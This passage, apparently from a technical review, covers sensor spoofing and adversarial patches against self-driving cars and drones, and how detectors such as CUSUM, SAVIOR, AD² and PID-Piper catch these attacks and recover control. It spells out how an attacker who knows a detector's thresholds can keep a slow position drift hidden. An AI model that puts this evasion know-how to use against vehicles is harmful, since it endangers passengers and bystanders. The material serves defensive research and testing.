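where c is OpenPilot's confidence, p_cautious the path between the cautious boundaries, and p_OpenPilot the original path. If c is 0.2 and the two paths lie 0.1 and 1 metre to the left of the lane centre, the car aims for 0.28 metres. The system also uses the most confident prediction from the last 0.35 seconds, and it brakes.

In closed-loop simulation, the ordinary system drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres and the defended one 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55 to 90 percent. Braking may account for part of the reduction, since a slower car drifts less, but the defence still reduced deviation by 66.8 percent on recorded highway images, where the speed was fixed. The defence processed about 20 frames per second, roughly OpenPilot's normal rate, and kept the car centred on a clean road.

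Jiao and colleagues tested their defence with the existing dirty road attack and did not design a new attack against it. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a patch that bends the detected lane lines while keeping the confidence high, so the cautious mode never starts. Another attacker could lower the confidence to make cars brake on a highway.

### How to judge a defence

1. Compare success rates with the defence on and off, each with no pattern, an unoptimized pattern and the attack. Runs with the defence on and no attack show what it costs in normal use.
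2. Include an attack method that played no part in training. New patches made with the same method are not enough, as the results for EDPA and AGSD show.
3. Optimize new patches against the complete defended system, with at least as much computation as for the undefended one. If the defence includes a detector, add its score to the attack's loss and try several weights. If part of the defence has no useful gradient, use black-box search or a differentiable substitute.
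4. If the adaptive attack fails, run it against a deliberately weakened version of the defence. If it fails there too, the optimizer may be at fault.
5. Try to trigger the defence with harmless patterns, and record whether the robot stops, brakes or hides something it needs to see.
6. Count false alarms per run as well as per image. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per image and independent errors, 87 percent of runs with 200 images would have at least one.
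7. Measure the longest delay on the robot's own computer, including the response after an alarm. A car at 20 metres per second travels two metres in a tenth of a second.
8. For a certified defence, measure the pattern's size in every frame from every camera. Check whether the proof covers the action or the whole task, and what the robot does when a check fails.
9. Repeat the test on the real machine with textured objects as well as flat patches.
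10. Compare the benefit with the cost. If a defence adds G points of success under attack and costs C points otherwise, it raises overall success only when more than C / (G + C) of runs are under attack. For SmolVLA, a small VLA in the study by Horiba and colleagues, the measured gain was 1.4 points with ten patch appearances per run and the cost was 4.8, so more than 77 percent of runs would have to be under attack.

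## Detecting false sensor data and keeping control

A vehicle can often recognize false sensor data by comparing it with other information. This comparison doesn't depend on what a patch or spoofed signal looks like. It can also supplement protections inside a sensor, such as random lidar timing or a stereo camera's check for ambiguous matches. But detecting false data is useful only if the vehicle can then do something safer than continue as before.

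### Three kinds of consistency

Comparing sensors can reveal false data. If a car's estimated position moves half a lane to the left, the lane lines in its camera image should shift too. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes lane detection as a defence against false sideways positions. The check can fail if an attacker falsifies the data from both sensors, for example with a road patch and a false satellite signal.

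A system can check whether its sensor data is consistent from one moment to the next. For example, a parked truck shouldn't vanish between camera frames. This check catches sudden changes more easily than gradual ones.

A drone's reported movement has to be consistent with its motor commands. Akowuah and Kong call such a rule a physical invariant, a property that always holds because the system follows physical laws.

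### Thresholds and slow drifts

A simple detector predicts the next reading ŷ, compares it with the actual reading y, and raises an alarm if

|y − ŷ| > τ

The residual is y − ŷ, and τ is the threshold. Suppose a vehicle measures its position ten times a second, and the residual normally has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. An attacker increases the position error by 5 centimetres at every reading. After ten seconds the measured position is 5 metres wrong, but the average residual is only 5 centimetres because each prediction starts from the previous false position.

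| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm in 10 s, no attack | Chance of an alarm in 10 s, slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 2.2 seconds | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 60 cm | 37 seconds | 24% | 30% |
| 80 cm | 26 minutes | 0.6% | 1.0% |

All three thresholds would almost certainly catch a sudden two-metre jump, but none separates the slow drift from ordinary noise. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual detectors can go a long time without raising an alarm under this kind of attack.

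A detector can also accumulate evidence. The CUSUM method keeps a running sum S and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold:

S_new = max(0, S + |y − ŷ| − b)

The constant b keeps S near zero in normal use. With b at 20 centimetres and an alarm at 1.6 metres, false alarms are about as rare as with the simple 80-centimetre threshold. A steady false residual of 30 centimetres triggers CUSUM after about 1.5 seconds, compared with 16 seconds on average for the simple test. CUSUM still misses the slow drift, because the drift raises the average size of the residual only from 16.0 to 16.5 centimetres, still below b.

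An attacker who knows the settings and controls the reading completely can stay just below each test's limit. The simple test allows a false movement of 80 centimetres per reading, or 8 metres per second. CUSUM allows one jump of up to 1.8 metres, then 20 centimetres per reading, or 2 metres per second. CUSUM therefore limits the harm from a hidden attack but doesn't prevent it.

Requiring repeated positive results before reporting an attack reduces false alarms but delays detection. The detector in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) reported a sensor attack only after two positive results in a row. If each test has a 0.5 percent chance of a false positive and the errors are independent, the chance of two false positives in a row is 1 in 40,000.

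### Better predictions with SAVIOR

A more accurate prediction leaves less room for a hidden attack, as Abdo, Malek and colleagues also point out. In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) predicted a drone's movement with 12 equations of motion, fitted the unknown values, such as the drone's mass, to flight data, and applied CUSUM to the residuals. They compared this method with an earlier detector that used a simpler linear model and summed errors over three-second windows.

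SAVIOR detected nearly all gyroscope attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the older detector when it caught nearly all the attacks. In individual demonstrations, SAVIOR detected a false satellite position after 0.2 seconds and a false lane position on a small car after 0.1 seconds.

The researchers also designed a separate adaptive attack to evade each detector. A 20-second attack on the altitude reading crashed the drone protected by the older detector without raising an alarm. With SAVIOR, the largest undetected attack changed the altitude only slightly, and the drone recovered afterwards.

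Simulated wind gusts caused false alarms in SAVIOR because its equations assumed still air. Adding a wind sensor to the simulation prevented the false alarms, but a real drone would then depend on another sensor. SAVIOR also took no action after an alarm.

### Overlapping cameras and consecutive frames

End-to-end driving policies often have no equations to check an image against. In *AD²* (February 2026), Sahu and colleagues instead trained a detector to look for inconsistencies between cameras and between frames. Besides the simulated blur and electromagnetic interference described earlier, they attacked Transfuser and Interfuser with ghost objects, which are nonexistent objects that an object detector may report. An attacker adds them by making small changes to pixels, which requires access to the image tensor.

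The table gives the lowest and highest driving scores across the attack settings.

| Attack | Transfuser, 100 without attack | Interfuser, 74.24 without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13–36 | 1.47–70 |
| Interference | 0.26–100 | 12.6–100 |
| Ghost objects | 1.13–60 | 35–70 |

Continuous blur reduced the scores by more than 99 percent for Transfuser and 98 percent for Interfuser. Untouched lidar data did not reliably protect either policy. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller for its smaller losses, but the policies differ in other ways. Some scores from this single route are also erratic. Transfuser scored lower when ghost objects appeared in every fourth frame (1.13) than when ghost objects of the same strength appeared in every frame (23.4).

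The detector receives images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments. A small network compresses each image into 64 numbers. One attention module compares the cameras' overlapping views, and another compares the two moments. The detector then outputs one of four labels: normal, blur, interference or ghost objects.

The detector made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card, far less than the 50 milliseconds between frames. But zero false alarms in 1,780 normal samples is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17 percent, which could mean one every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second.

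The perfect score also covers only the three attack types the detector was trained on. Sahu and colleagues report no test on a fourth. A comparison method trained only on normal images could distinguish them from blurred images, but not from images with interference or ghost objects. A new, subtle attack might therefore go unnoticed.

It is also unclear how much the consistency checks contributed. CyberDet, an older detector that uses differences within an image, reached 98.1 percent accuracy, so the simulated attacks may leave traces that a network can recognize without comparing images from different cameras or times. Removing each attention module in turn would help show how much the checks contributed.

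The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it would require very precise sound or radio signals, but their argument doesn't apply to ghost objects added in software. They tested the detector on recorded images and left the car's response to an alarm for future work.

### Comparing lidar scans between cars

A car can also check its lidar against another car's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, had each car mark the ground covered by every obstacle, plus the ground hidden behind it. If U_A and U_B are the areas marked by cars A and B, the area to avoid is

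U_A ∩ U_B

A false obstacle that only car A detects is discarded because car B's scan shows that the ground is empty. If false points in front of a pedestrian hide the pedestrian from car A, the ground behind those points is still marked as hidden, and car B's scan narrows down where the pedestrian is. The researchers proved that a real obstacle stays in the area to avoid if it lies where the two scans overlap.

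The proof assumes at most one attack at a time and at most one spoofed lidar. An attacker with two coordinated spoofers could put the same false obstacle in both scans. A dishonest neighbour could send a scan of an empty road, which would remove a real pedestrian from the area to avoid. The method also assumes that the false points lie between the lidar and the hidden object, so the proof may not cover high-frequency removal, which scatters points at random distances.

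The evidence comes from four CARLA scenarios with two cars 20 metres apart: one without an attack, one with a false obstacle and two with a hidden pedestrian. The method identified all four correctly. In a separate run, a controller that treated the marked area as forbidden drove a car about 9.5 metres without entering it. Zhang and colleagues report no success rate over varied traffic and do not consider attacks on the cars' positions.

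Comparing vehicles with one another can't reveal an error they all share. If a spoofer shifts every drone in a swarm by the same amount, the distances between their reported positions don't change. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) therefore uses a few drones with an independent absolute reference to correct the rest. In simulations with eight drones, the corrected position error was 0.39 metres, while the satellite positions had drifted by 10.1 metres.

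### Keeping control after an alarm

A vehicle can keep flying by replacing a suspicious sensor reading with a prediction. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of the vehicle to create a "software sensor" for each physical one. The predictions become less reliable the longer they run without correction.

In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural network to imitate the vehicle's ordinary controller. Both run at the same time, and if their outputs differ too much, the network takes over until the attack ends. The researchers tested this on 30 simulated missions with sudden attacks on satellite positioning or the gyroscope. To count as completed, a mission had to end within 10 metres of its destination.

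| Method | Completed | Missed destination | Crashed or stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID-Piper | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Software sensors | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| SAVIOR with added recovery | 0 | 5 | 25 |

The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it may exaggerate PID-Piper's advantage. The researchers had to rebuild the software-sensor method and added their own recovery function to SAVIOR. They also excluded persistent, drastic attacks and attacks on all sensors at once.

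PID-Piper reports a false-positive rate of zero because it counts a needless takeover only if the mission then fails. Its network took over needlessly in 3 of 30 missions without an attack, or about once per half hour of flight, and the vehicle completed all three.

Tighter thresholds also limited the effect of undetected attacks. On simulated missions of up to five kilometres, the largest such attack pushed the vehicle about 10 metres off course with PID-Piper, whose threshold was about 18 degrees, and 70 metres with SAVIOR, whose threshold was 60 degrees.

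Later systems try to identify which sensor is false. Pattabiraman (2022) says that PID-Piper can't handle simultaneous attacks on several sensors. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes PID-Piper's successor, DeLorean, which diagnoses the attacked sensor and substitutes earlier recorded states until the attack ends. In *VIMU*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a more detailed flight model and a buffer for inertial readings to limit fast attacks on the motion sensors.

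*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tracks the probability that each sensor is under attack and disables only the suspicious ones. It can also probe the system to decide between competing explanations. This caution matters because attacks are rare, so a single alarm may well be false. Suppose one sensor in 1,000 is under attack, and a detector raises an alarm for 95 percent of attacked sensors and 1 percent of normal ones. After one alarm, the probability of an attack is about 9 percent. A second, independent alarm for the same sensor raises it to 90 percent.

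A vehicle can avoid crashing during a sensor attack but still end up somewhere dangerous. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) describe an earlier recovery policy that saved a drone from a gyroscope attack but let it sink to 15 metres, below its 25-metre minimum. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy that also keeps the vehicle within altitude limits and flight boundaries and away from obstacles. It recovered the vehicle in 92.1 percent of attacks and prevented violations of these rules in 87.5 percent. The attacks affected only one sensor at a time.

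### Dropping a sensor, slowing down or stopping

The right response depends on what the remaining sensors can still measure.

| Response | When it is reasonable | What an attacker could gain by triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the sensor | Other sensors can replace it for long enough | The vehicle depends on fewer sensors, which are easier to deceive |
| Slow down | The remaining sensors can see beyond the stopping distance | Delay |
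| Stop or land | A safe place is within reach | Control over where the vehicle stops |

A drone that stops using satellite positioning may have to calculate its position from its accelerometer. A constant accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the calculated position off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The drone can therefore rely on the accelerometer only briefly before it needs another source of position, such as a camera.

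Slowing down reduces how far a car needs to see. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h but 10 metres from 30 km/h. If an attack hides everything beyond 15 metres, the car can still drive safely at the lower speed, as long as it measures nearby objects correctly.

A sudden stop can be more dangerous than the false reading. Suppose two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 20 metres per second, and a false alarm makes the front car brake hard. If the rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the rear car travels 30 metres before it starts to brake and, with equal braking, hits the front car. If the front car slowed at only 2 metres per second squared, the gap would shrink by about 2 metres during the reaction time, leaving the rear driver room to respond.

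An attacker can exploit a forced stop without controlling the policy or creating a convincing obstacle. The half-second stereo attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues triggered emergency braking by producing a false distance measurement. If a detector stops the car whenever the camera input looks suspicious, crude interference might also stop it. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) studies physical attacks that exploit a driving planner's caution. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman warn that an emergency landing could put a drone in an unsafe area or in the attacker's hands.

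A graded response gives the attacker less control. The vehicle could first slow gently and check the suspicious reading against independent sensors, then stop only if it can no longer see far enough to continue. It should still brake hard immediately when a trusted sensor detects an imminent collision. It also needs a rule for resuming, because an attacker could otherwise keep it stopped indefinitely by repeating a brief signal.

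A tester should try to trigger the alarm in traffic, with the detector connected to the controls, and record any rear-end collisions, where the vehicle stops, and any delays.
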